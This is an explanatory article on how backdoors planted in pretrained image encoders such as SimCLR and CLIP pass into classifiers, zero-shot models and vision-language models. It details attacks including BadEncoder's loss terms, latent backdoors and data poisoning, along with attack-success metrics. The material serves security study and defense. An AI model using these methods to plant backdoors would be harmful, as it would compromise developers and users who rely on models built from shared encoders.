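# How backdoors in pretrained image encoders pass into the models built on them

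## Pretrained encoders, how they are reused, and what a backdoor is

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. Other models then use these numbers instead of the pixels. A company or research group trains the encoder once, often on millions of images, and publishes its weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). Developers download the weights and build other models on top of the encoder, known as downstream models, such as a classifier for X-rays or a chatbot that answers questions about photographs.

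Reusing a pretrained encoder saves a great deal of computing, but it leaves downstream developers dependent on weights they did not train and cannot easily inspect. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of the image. If an encoder has a backdoor, the models built on it may show the same behavior, even if their developers used only clean data. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the encoder came to produce its feature vectors and how much of the encoder the downstream developer changes.

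### How contrastive training shapes a feature vector

The useful information in a feature vector lies in how it compares with other vectors, since a single entry has no agreed meaning. A good encoder maps two pictures of dogs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and a picture of a truck to a vector that points in a different one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Contrastive training directly raises this similarity for items that belong together and lowers it for items that do not.

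*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to images that have neither labels nor captions. Its method, SimCLR, takes a batch of N images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colors and blurring. The encoder turns each variant into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers in the standard set-up, and a small extra network, the projection head, compresses that to 128 numbers. For each variant, the training task is to identify which of the other 2N − 1 variants in the batch comes from the same photograph. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The probabilities come from a softmax (exponentials, scaled to sum to one) over the cosine similarities between the compressed vectors, after division by a constant called the temperature. With a batch of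 8,192 images, there are 16,382 wrong answers for each right one. After training, the projection head is discarded and only the encoder is kept.

This procedure does not specify which features the network should use. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph tend to share a color distribution, so color histograms alone are enough to match them. They suspected that networks take this shortcut when cropping is the only variation, which is why they added color distortion. A backdoor trigger is also a feature, and an encoder can learn it if it helps to lower the loss.

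Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, put a caption in the place of the second variant. Their model, CLIP, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, and they trained both from scratch on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and let τ be the temperature, which training adjusts along with the weights. The loss is

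$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The loss falls as the N matching pairs move together and the N² − N mismatched pairs move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 incorrect ones. Unlike SimCLR, this method puts images and text in the same space, where a developer can compare them directly.

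### Four ways to reuse an encoder

Few developers could repeat such training. The largest ResNet version of CLIP (ResNets are a standard family of image networks) took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Reusing an encoder takes far less computation, and the least demanding method is to keep it frozen, so that none of its weights change. The developer runs labeled images through the encoder, collects the feature vectors and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier is a single linear layer, it is called a linear probe. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy with a linear probe on SimCLR features on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of objects. Frozen encoders are still in everyday use. For example, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses simple probes on CLIP and on newer encoders such as SigLIP and DINOv3.

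Fine-tuning continues training the encoder. Full fine-tuning updates all of the encoder's weights along with the new classifier. Partial fine-tuning updates only some of the weights, such as those in the last few layers, or trains small add-on matrices, as in the popular method LoRA. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports one LoRA run that updated 2.54% of the parameters. Radford and colleagues note that full fine-tuning beats linear classifiers on most image classification datasets. They still used linear probes to assess CLIP's features, because fine-tuning adapts the features to each new dataset and can mask failures of pretraining. This adaptation may also overwrite a backdoor, whereas a linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged.

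Zero-shot classification requires no downstream training. It uses a paired image encoder and text encoder, such as CLIP's. The developer writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and passes the sentences through the text encoder. A new image is assigned to the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Radford and colleagues interpret this as a linear classifier whose weights are generated by the text encoder. On that reading, a zero-shot classifier is the same kind of model as a linear probe, but its weights come from a different source. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images on which that network was trained.

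The encoder can also become the visual part of a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that receives the encoder's output and answers in text. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give the structure in a form that covers most such systems:

$$p(a\mid x,q)=f\big(a\mid P(E(x)),\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\big)$$

Here x is the picture, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, f the language model, and emb(q) the question in the language model's numerical form. P is the projector, a small network that converts image features into that same form, so the language model processes them like words. The encoder supplies one vector for each patch of the picture, whereas a classifier normally takes one vector for the whole picture. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the VLM LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix on top of CLIP. The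 LLaVA set-up in *OnceSelect* (2026) instead has a two-layer projector, which maps CLIP's 1,024 numbers per patch to the 4,096 that the language model takes as input.

VLM developers differ in which weights they train. The standard LLaVA recipe, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies it, first trains the projector alone, then trains the projector and language model together, and keeps the encoder frozen throughout. Other developers train the encoder too. It is not entirely clear which approach is more common. Lee and colleagues write that most current VLMs are built by updating the encoder and language model together, whereas *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes frozen encoders as common and the results of experiments comparing the two approaches as mixed. Frozen encoders are still reused in very large models. Lee and colleagues attached the vision encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter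 model that could not process images. They trained only a 50-million-parameter projector, so any defect in the encoder would have carried over unchanged.

### What counts as a backdoor

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. One of their models classifies US road signs, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs is less than 1% below a clean model's. But an attacker can make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the stop sign. The sticky note is the trigger, and the speed limit sign is the target class, which is the label the attacker wants every input with the trigger to receive. Gu and colleagues also consider untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label.

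Gu and colleagues created this behavior mainly by adding images containing the trigger, with false labels, to the training data. This adds no component to the network, since whatever recognizes the sticky note is in the same weights as everything else. A customer who examines the model will find the expected layers and accuracy. Gu and colleagues then tested an early version of the inheritance problem by retraining the US model to classify Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

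For encoders, *DeDe* (2024) offers a compact definition. Let f be the clean encoder and f* the altered one, and let x be an ordinary image and x* the same image with the trigger. Then f(x), f(x*) and f*(x) are all the same vector, and only f*(x*) is different. Both the model and the input have to be altered before anything unusual happens. (With real encoders the equalities hold only approximately.)

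An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has modified slightly so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. The attacker does not change the model, so Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Universal adversarial perturbations blur the distinction between adversarial examples and backdoors. These are single patterns that cause a clean model to make errors on many different images and even carry over to other architectures. Such a pattern looks very much like a backdoor trigger, and only testing it on a clean model can show which it is.

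Poisoning means tampering with training data. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor or simply to damage the model. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on collaborative training in which control of 10% of the data was enough to have one class misclassified 99% of the time. A validation set would expose that damage, and the model would probably never reach users. A backdoored model passes the same check because the validation images carry no trigger. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image in advance and gets the model to mislabel it without a trigger. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) covers both targeted poisoning and backdoors.

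### Who could plant one in an encoder

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) describe what they say is the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning, which trains encoders without human labels. They consider two possible attackers. One is the encoder's provider, who controls the pretraining data, the training run and the published weights. The other is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, inserts a backdoor and republishes it, for instance on GitHub, in the hope that others will use it.

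Both attackers, the provider and the third party, start from a clean encoder and alter its weights using a shadow dataset, which is a collection of unlabeled images. The provider can use the pretraining data, while the third party may have to use other images. They also need at least one reference image, an ordinary picture of the target class, which they can take from the web. And they have to guess what downstream developers will build, since "stop sign" is useless as a target if the downstream classifier sorts food. Some attacks require a more accurate guess. The attacker described by Jin and colleagues must collect a small labeled dataset from the same family of tasks, such as public chest X-rays if the intended victim is a pneumonia detector.

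Carlini and Terzis consider a much weaker attacker, who never handles the weights. Models like CLIP learn from web data that no human reviews, so this attacker plants a few hundred doctored image–caption pairs among millions and waits for an honest provider to train on them. The attacker does not control the architecture, the training procedure, the rest of the data or the final label. In supervised training an attacker can attach a false label to an image directly, but here the attacker can only try to shift the image's feature vector and hope that some later classifier puts it into the wrong class. The attacker still needs captions that fit the target class, but can find these by searching for its name in the training captions.

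Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the downstream data or interfere with the training of the classifier, and the other two papers assume the same. The downstream developer seldom knows what happened upstream. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has neither the pretraining data nor access to the pretraining pipeline, which seems true of most people who download an encoder.

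Choosing an encoder carefully protects a developer from only some attackers. Jia and colleagues concede that their attack works only on customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source, so downloading from a reputable provider's official page would defeat an attacker who republishes a tampered encoder. That precaution does not protect against planted training data, which can put a backdoor in a reputable provider's encoder without the provider's knowledge.

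### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker has to keep it close to the accuracy that the same downstream model would have with a clean encoder, or the victim may notice. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the downstream model assigns to the target class. For N test images $x_i$, a trigger t, a downstream model g and a target class $y_t$,

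$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i:\ g(x_i\oplus t)=y_t\}$$

where ⊕ means placing the trigger on the image and # counts the cases. For untargeted attacks this makes no sense, and researchers report how many triggered images the model gets wrong.

An ASR can be misleading without the clean encoder's rate for comparison. Jia and colleagues built classifiers for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from Google Street View, on frozen encoders and chose the digit one as the target class. With the backdoored encoder, 99.14% of triggered images were classified as ones. With the clean encoder, which had no backdoor to activate, the figure was still 37.53%. One is the most common digit in SVHN, and every image of a one that the classifier recognizes counts as a success for the attacker. The classifier built on the clean encoder was also right on only 58.5% of ordinary test images, so part of the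 37.53% presumably consists of other digits that it mistook for ones.

The baseline attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that a model built on a clean encoder assigns to the target class. An attack's ASR is hard to interpret without it. Jia and colleagues measured a baseline of 2.79% on a dataset of traffic signs in 43 categories, so an attack that reached 40% there would be a considerable success. The same result on SVHN would show almost no effect, because the baseline there is already close to 40%.

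Jin and colleagues deal with the problem differently, through a stricter count that they call the flip rate. It includes only images that belong to another class, that the model assigns to some non-target class when there is no trigger, and that move to the target class when there is one. With $y_i$ for the true class of image i,

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y_t,\ g(x_i)\neq y_t,\ g(x_i\oplus t)=y_t\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y_t\}}$$

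This matters more when there are fewer classes. Suppose that a test set has two classes of equal size, the classifier is perfect and the trigger does nothing. The ASR is then 50% and the flip rate is zero. Jin and colleagues report a result close to this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images with the classes "tumor" and "no tumor". With "no tumor" as the target, an older attack called Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.02% on a ResNet-50 and a flip rate of 1.89%. Almost all of its apparent success came from images that showed no tumor, or in which the model missed the tumor even without the trigger. Jin and colleagues' own attack had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%. Part of that difference arises because images that the model already mistakes for the target class stay in the denominator of the flip rate but cannot flip. A classifier that makes any such mistakes therefore cannot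 have a flip rate of 100%.

A high flip rate still needs to be compared with a baseline, the flip rate of a clean encoder under the same trigger. A high rate shows that the trigger changed the model's answers, but a universal adversarial perturbation would change a clean model's answers too. The plain white square that Jia and colleagues used is unlikely to act as such a perturbation. This is more likely when attackers optimize the trigger pattern against simulated fine-tuned models, as Jin and colleagues do, so the baseline matters more in those cases.

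Experiments on defenses need another measure because, after a repair, the ASR may be close to zero while the model still misclassifies triggered images into classes other than the attacker's target. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore also report poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly.

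## Why a classifier on a frozen encoder inherits the backdoor

A classifier on a frozen encoder receives only feature vectors, so it cannot use any information the encoder leaves out of them. Suppose a backdoored encoder gives a photograph of a cat with the trigger the same feature vector as an ordinary photograph of a truck. The classifier applies a fixed rule to the vector, so it must give both pictures the same label. If it labels the truck correctly, it therefore labels the cat as a truck too. Researchers call this a feature collision, and they also use the term when the two vectors are almost the same.

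Training the classifier on clean data does not remove the backdoor. If the encoder gives a triggered cat and a truck the same vector, the classifier must give them the same label, however much clean data the developer collects. If the vectors differ slightly, a classifier could in principle separate them, but the developer's training set has no triggered images, so training does not teach it to. Careful training may even help the attacker, because a classifier that recognizes trucks more reliably will also label the triggered cat a truck more reliably.

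The classifier's weights need not be unusual. A well-made backdoored encoder gives clean images almost the same vectors as the original encoder, so a developer who trains on either one gets nearly the same classifier. The backdoor stays in the encoder, and the classifier only assigns labels to the encoder's vectors. Jia and colleagues suspect that this is why a detector they ran on downstream classifiers did no better than chance.

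### How close the vectors have to be

Real encoders do not produce perfect collisions. The 2026 threat model of Chen, Dong and colleagues requires only that the encoder map triggered images into the target class's cluster of vectors. Whether a vector is close enough to be classified as the target depends on the classifier, and for a linear probe the condition is simple.

A linear classifier computes a score for each class: the dot product of the feature vector with that class's weights, plus a constant called the bias. It picks the class with the highest score. Let d be the target class's weights minus those of one rival class, and let b be the target's bias minus the rival's. The target's lead over the rival at a vector v is then m(v) = d·v + b, known as the margin. Let r be the feature vector of a reference image from the target class, and let z be that of a triggered image. Then

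$$m(z)=m(r)+d\cdot(z-r)\ \ge\ m(r)-\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert z-r\rVert$$

The equality only rewrites z as r plus the difference between them. The inequality is that of Cauchy and Schwarz, by which a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths. The triggered image therefore gets the target label over this rival whenever

$$m(r)>\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert z-r\rVert$$

A task with 43 classes has 42 rivals, and the condition has to hold against each of them.

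Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this condition in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* while studying how far a small disturbance of an image can shift its feature vector before a linear classifier might change its answer. Their two vectors come from an image and a slightly altered copy, but the proof doesn't depend on that, so it also applies to a truck and a triggered cat. The margin that keeps a classifier's answer stable under small disturbances therefore also preserves the attacker's label when the triggered cat's features only approximately match the truck's.

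For example, suppose feature vectors have only two numbers, d = (1, −1) and there is no bias, so the target wins whenever the first number is larger than the second. Let the reference vector be r = (0.96, 0.28) and the triggered vector be z = (0.8, 0.6). The margin at r is 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68. The difference z − r is (−0.16, 0.32), whose length is about 0.36, and the length of d is about 1.41, so the bound, which is the product of these lengths, is about 0.51. Since 0.68 is larger than 0.51, the triggered image also gets the target label. Computing the margin at z directly gives the same result, since the target leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the same picture without the trigger has the vector (0.28, 0.96), the target trails by 0.68 and the classifier picks the rival.

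Dividing both sides of the condition by the length of d turns the left side into the distance from r to the boundary where the classifier switches to the rival, which is about 0.48 in the example. Any triggered vector closer to r than that is on r's side of the boundary, so the attacker does not need an exact match. The attacker has more room for error if the reference image is a typical, easily recognized member of its class.

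The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that an encoder is safe. The vector (1.96, 1.28) is so far from r that the bound rises to 2, yet the target still leads by 0.68 because the move from r runs parallel to the boundary. In experiments by Nern and colleagues with adversarial disturbances, every prediction that met the condition withstood the disturbances, and so did some that did not meet it.

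Many downstream classifiers have hidden layers and are not linear. An exact collision works just as well against them, because any classifier gives identical inputs the same label. For a near collision, we replace ‖d‖ with the largest rate at which the target's lead can change as the feature vector moves. That rate is hard to calculate for a deep network, so experiments are needed to determine whether the label carries over.

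### The latent backdoor of 2019

Feature collision began as a way to poison a classifier's training data without changing the encoder. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, describes an attacker who wants a classifier to label a particular photograph, such as one of a dog, as a fish. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a fish so that it still looks like a fish but its feature vector nearly matches the dog's. An honest expert labels it a fish, the developer trains on it, and the classifier's boundary shifts so that the dog is also classified as a fish. When only the last layer was retrained on top of a frozen encoder, a single poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

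That attacker has to know which encoder the victim uses, because two pictures that are close together in one encoder's feature space may be far apart in another's, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains. An attacker who supplies the encoder doesn't have this problem, because the victim computes every feature vector with the attacker's weights.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, moved the tampering into the pretrained model. They studied the ordinary reuse of supervised classifiers, in which a developer downloads a large "teacher" model, replaces its final classification layer, and trains only the last layer or two on new data to get a "student". A conventional backdoor ties the trigger to one of the teacher's output labels, which the developer discards along with the final layer. The teacher may also have no label for the class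 the attacker wants to target. For example, a model trained on celebrities has no label for an employee of the company that will later use it.

Yao and colleagues therefore designed a "latent backdoor", which ties the trigger to the output of an internal layer. The attacker temporarily adds the target to the teacher's task, using pictures of the target and of similar non-targets. The attacker adjusts the weights until triggered images produce nearly the same output at the chosen layer as real pictures of the target, then restores the teacher's original classification layer. The published model has no label for the target, so checking only its answers won't reveal the backdoor. The attacker also recommends which layers to freeze, as publishers of such models commonly do.

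According to a lemma in the same paper, the backdoor becomes active in the student with high probability if the attacker works at layer K, the student freezes at least the first K layers, and the target is one of the student's labels. The lemma holds because the student copies the first K layers unchanged, so triggered images and real pictures of the target still produce nearly the same output at layer K. Every later layer depends only on that output, so the similarity carries through to the final answer regardless of how the developer trains those layers. If the student labels real pictures of the target correctly with some high probability, it assigns triggered images to the target with the same probability.

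In effect, the first K layers are a frozen encoder and the rest is a downstream classifier. The proof is informal where it moves from "nearly the same output" to the same label, because that step needs a sufficient margin, which the lemma does not provide. The assumption about layer K also matters, since the attack's success fell to zero when training a student model also updated a layer before K.

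Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the first, the teacher recognized the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the student 5 to 9. In the second, the teacher was trained on German traffic signs and the student on American ones. In the third, the student recognized 65 people whose faces were not in the teacher's training data. In the fourth, the teacher recognized faces and the student identified 520 people by their irises. With 3 to 50 pictures of the target, the ASR was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three tasks. With a single picture, the average ASR was 46.6% for digits, 70.1% for traffic signs, 78.6% for irises and 92.4% for faces. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak result for digits to the model having only four layers, and so less capacity to learn the backdoor.

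Clean accuracy with the backdoored teacher was slightly higher than with an untouched one in three of the tasks, but in face recognition it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which an attentive developer might notice. Yao and colleagues optimized the trigger's colors on the teacher before injecting the backdoor, so the baseline ASR would be especially useful here, but they do not list it beside these results. The optimization clearly mattered, since random patterns on traffic signs gave an ASR below 20%.

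In these tests the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same source as the student's training data. Yao and colleagues also tried a more realistic set-up, in which the attacker photographed American stop signs with a smartphone and the student was trained on a standard dataset. The ASR was again 100%, and it averaged 67.1% when the attacker used a single photograph. It was 99.8% for politicians' faces, where the attacker used low-resolution headshots from the web and the developer used frames from YouTube videos. A collision that the attacker sets up with one collection of pictures can evidently hold for another, provided the encoder gives both collections similar vectors.

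### BadEncoder and its three aims

The latent backdoor still needs a labeled dataset close to the victim's task. BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, needs only an unlabeled shadow dataset and a reference image. It continues training a clean encoder on a loss with three terms, each of which rewards similarity between feature vectors:

- The collision term pulls the vectors of triggered shadow images toward the vector of the reference image.
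- The anchor term keeps the reference image's vector close to where the clean encoder put it.
- The utility term keeps the vectors of ordinary shadow images close to where the clean encoder put them.

The names "collision" and "anchor" are descriptive. Jia and colleagues group these two terms together as the effectiveness loss.

The collision term alone would create a collision somewhere in feature space, but a classifier might not label that point a truck. The anchor term keeps the collision at the point where a clean encoder puts the reference truck, presumably near other trucks. An encoder that gave every picture the reference truck's vector would satisfy both terms but be useless to any classifier. The utility term rules this out and also keeps the downstream developer from noticing a loss of accuracy.

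Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the effect on a classifier for STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target. The full attack had an ASR of 99.73%. Without the collision term, the ASR fell to 9.48%, about the same as the baseline of 10.38%. Without the anchor term, it was 59.15%. If all triggered images had received the same vector, the ASR would have been close to either zero or 100%, so the triggered vectors must have been spread over both sides of a class boundary. Removing the utility term lowered clean accuracy from about 76% to 50%. It also lowered the ASR to 9.09%, even though the utility term has no direct part in the collision. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged features made the classifier worse in general, so it mislabeled the reference truck too.

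The main experiments used SimCLR to pretrain a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on either CIFAR10 (another ten-class set of small photographs) or STL10. The attacker had one reference image from the web and 50,000 shadow images from the pretraining data. The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel white square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, covering about a tenth of it. Jia and colleagues then froze the encoder and used clean data to train classifiers with two hidden layers. In the table, GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs and SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

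| Pretraining data | Downstream task | Baseline ASR | ASR | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
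| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |

The ASR is at least 95% in every case, and clean accuracy usually changes by less than one percentage point. The exception is house numbers, where clean accuracy is about ten points higher with the backdoored encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for this noisy dataset. The gain also shows that the utility term preserves the encoder's features only on shadow images. Here those were photographs of animals and vehicles, so the features for digits could change.

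These results could in principle have a cause other than a feature collision, so Jia and colleagues also compared the feature vectors. Triggered test images had a much higher cosine similarity to the reference image with the backdoored encoder than with the clean one. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a higher cosine means a smaller distance in the margin condition. In the earlier example, the cosine between z and r is 0.936, and any triggered vector of length 1 whose cosine with r is above about 0.884 would have met the condition.

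The details of the classifier hardly affected the attack's success. In the STL10 experiment, Jia and colleagues varied the number of neurons, the length of training and the learning rate, and the ASR stayed between 94% and 100%. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which have no hidden layers, on publicly available encoders that carry the BadEncoder backdoor. Before any defense, the ASR was between 98.7% and 99.8%. This is good evidence that a different kind of classifier also inherits the backdoor, but weaker evidence that other people can plant it equally well, because Peng and colleagues used encoders that already had it.

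The attack also worked on a larger encoder, which Google had trained on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues used 1% of the ImageNet training images as the shadow dataset, and all three downstream classifiers had an ASR of at least 98.9%. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When each of three target classes in STL10 had its own colored square as a trigger, every trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time. When each of three downstream tasks had its own trigger, the ASR was 93.35% for traffic signs and 100% for the other two.

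Jia and colleagues also tested the latent backdoor in their own setting. Even when the attacker had half of the downstream test images from the other classes, its attack success rate was between 12.6% and 24.2%, compared with about 99% for BadEncoder. They attribute the gap to the older attack backdooring a classifier built on the encoder, while BadEncoder optimizes the encoder directly. The comparison is not entirely fair to the latent backdoor, because they gave it a single image of the target, the condition under which it had done worst in the original tests by Yao and colleagues.

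### What the attacker has to get right

When a triggered image collides with the reference image, the classifier gives both the same label. If the downstream task has no truck class, the attacker cannot make the classifier answer "truck". Peng and colleagues backdoored CLIP's image encoder with "truck" as the target and tested it on Food101, a dataset of dishes, and VOC2007, a dataset of everyday objects. Neither has a truck class, so they added pictures of trucks to both training sets. Linear probes then had an ASR of 97.91% on Food101 and 99.83% on VOC2007, although the attack had not been designed for either dataset. Without the added trucks, a food classifier would presumably have assigned most triggered pictures to whichever dish the reference truck resembled. That error might still be harmful, but the attacker would not have chosen the label.

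The attack fails if the classifier mislabels the reference image, even when that image belongs to the target class. Jia and colleagues repeated the STL10 attack with three different pictures of trucks from the web. The classifier recognized the first truck and mislabeled the other two. The ASR was 99.73% with the first, 11.64% with the second and 0.23% with the third. The figure for the third truck is far below the baseline of 10.38%, so the trigger did have an effect. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, and the classifier gave nearly all of them another label when the white square was added. The trigger had made the encoder produce features close to those of the reference image, but the classifier did not label those features as a truck.

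In terms of the margin condition, m(r) was negative for at least one rival. Matching the reference more closely only makes the wrong label more certain. The attacker cannot check for this problem directly without access to the downstream classifier, but can guard against it by using several reference images. With all three trucks together, the attack success rate was 99.24%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly labeled reference is enough. They do not explain why the two bad references did no harm. A single triggered vector cannot match three different points, and the collision term is lowest when the vector points in their average direction. Perhaps the classifier labels that direction as truck, even though it mislabels two of the three references.

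The collision term applies only to shadow images, but the collision must also extend to the victim's triggered images, which come from a different task and were never available to the attacker. Jia and colleagues tested how much the choice of shadow images matters, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and 10,000 shadow images from one of three sources. Images from the pretraining data gave an ASR of 98.2% to 99.6%, and new images of the same kind did almost as well. Food photographs from Food101 gave an ASR of 98.15% on STL10, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers, the last still far above the baseline of 37.53%. Clean accuracy in all three tasks was about the same as with a clean encoder or slightly higher. A third party who republishes someone else's encoder therefore does not need the original training data, though a poor substitute makes the attack somewhat less reliable.

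An encoder can easily detect a white square in any picture. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) kept BadEncoder's three loss terms but replaced the square with faint noise that a separate network computes for each image. On an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, this attack had an ASR of 96.57% on STL10, 65.19% on traffic signs and only 24.41% on house numbers, where the baseline was 20.98%. Clean accuracy on traffic signs also dropped from 81.84% to 64.92%. The noise was weaker for traffic signs and house numbers than for STL10, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, if the encoder has trouble recognizing a trigger outside the shadow dataset, the trigger will not reliably produce a collision, and the downstream classifier will inherit little of the backdoor.

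Wang and colleagues also ran the original BadEncoder for comparison, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with the table above. For an encoder pretrained on STL10 and a classifier for house numbers, Jia and colleagues report an ASR of 97.64%. Wang and colleagues measured 23.37%, which is below their own baseline of 34.48%. They used a smaller classifier, but Jia and colleagues found that classifier size makes almost no difference, at least on STL10. A reference image that the backdoored classifier mislabels would produce such a low ASR, but Wang and colleagues write that theirs were labeled correctly. The cause is unclear. Their other two results for BadEncoder on this encoder, 94.35% on CIFAR10 and 88.36% on traffic signs, are also lower than those of Jia and colleagues, but by much less.

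## Zero-shot classifiers and encoders trained on image-text pairs

A zero-shot classifier built on CLIP is in effect a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder, so it inherits a backdoor in the image encoder for the same reason a probe does. The developer does no training that could weaken the backdoor.

### Class vectors from the text encoder

Let f(x) be the image encoder's vector for image x, and let $w_c$ be the text encoder's vector for the sentence that describes class c, both scaled to length 1. The classifier picks the class with the largest $w_c\cdot f(x)$, which is the cosine similarity. With trigger t and target class $y_t$, an attack on x therefore succeeds exactly when

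$$w_{y_t}\cdot f(x\oplus t)\;>\;w_c\cdot f(x\oplus t)\quad\text{for every other class } c.$$

The triggered image has to be closer to the target's description than to any other description on the developer's list. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a photograph of a dog, with "truck" as the target.

| Description (illustration only) | Similarity without the trigger | Similarity with the trigger |
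|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | **0.27** | 0.18 |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| "A photo of a truck." | 0.15 | **0.24** |

Only the order within a column matters. The triggered picture is less similar to the truck sentence (0.24) than the clean picture was to the dog sentence (0.27), but the attack succeeds because the other two sentences score below 0.24 for the triggered picture. If the developer added a "bus" class whose sentence scored 0.25 for that picture, the classifier would answer "bus". It would still answer "dog" if the developer left out the truck class.

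Because a zero-shot classifier needs no further training, an attacker can also test the trigger before releasing the encoder. CLIP's text encoder is public, so the attacker can build the classifier from likely class names and check whether the trigger works. With a linear probe, the attacker has to guess what weights the developer will end up with.

An attacker has to preserve clean features more carefully when the target is a zero-shot classifier than when it is a trained probe. Suppose the tampering applied the same rotation to all image vectors. A probe trained afterwards would learn rotated weights and lose no accuracy, but a zero-shot classifier would fail because its text vectors would not have moved. Jia and colleagues cite the fixed text vectors as a reason for BadEncoder's utility term.

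### Changing the weights of CLIP's image encoder

An attacker can backdoor CLIP either by modifying the image encoder's weights and leaving the text encoder unchanged, or by planting mismatched image–caption pairs in the training data.

BadEncoder trains the image encoder to give triggered images nearly the same embedding as a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck. Its loss does not use text, but CLIP's training has already placed that photograph close to sentences about trucks, so the triggered images end up close to those sentences too.

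Jia and colleagues tested their backdoor attack on OpenAI's CLIP model. They had no access to its training data, so they used CIFAR10's training images as the shadow dataset. They then built zero-shot classifiers and also trained classifiers with two hidden layers on the frozen encoder's features.

| Classifier | Task | Target class | Baseline ASR | ASR | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
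|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | STL10 | truck | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| Trained | GTSRB | priority sign | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| Trained | SVHN | one | 20.79% | 99.99% | 70.60% | 70.27% |
| Zero-shot | STL10 | truck | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
| Zero-shot | GTSRB | stop sign | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |
| Zero-shot | SVHN | zero | 53.55% | 100.00% | 11.73% | 11.16% |

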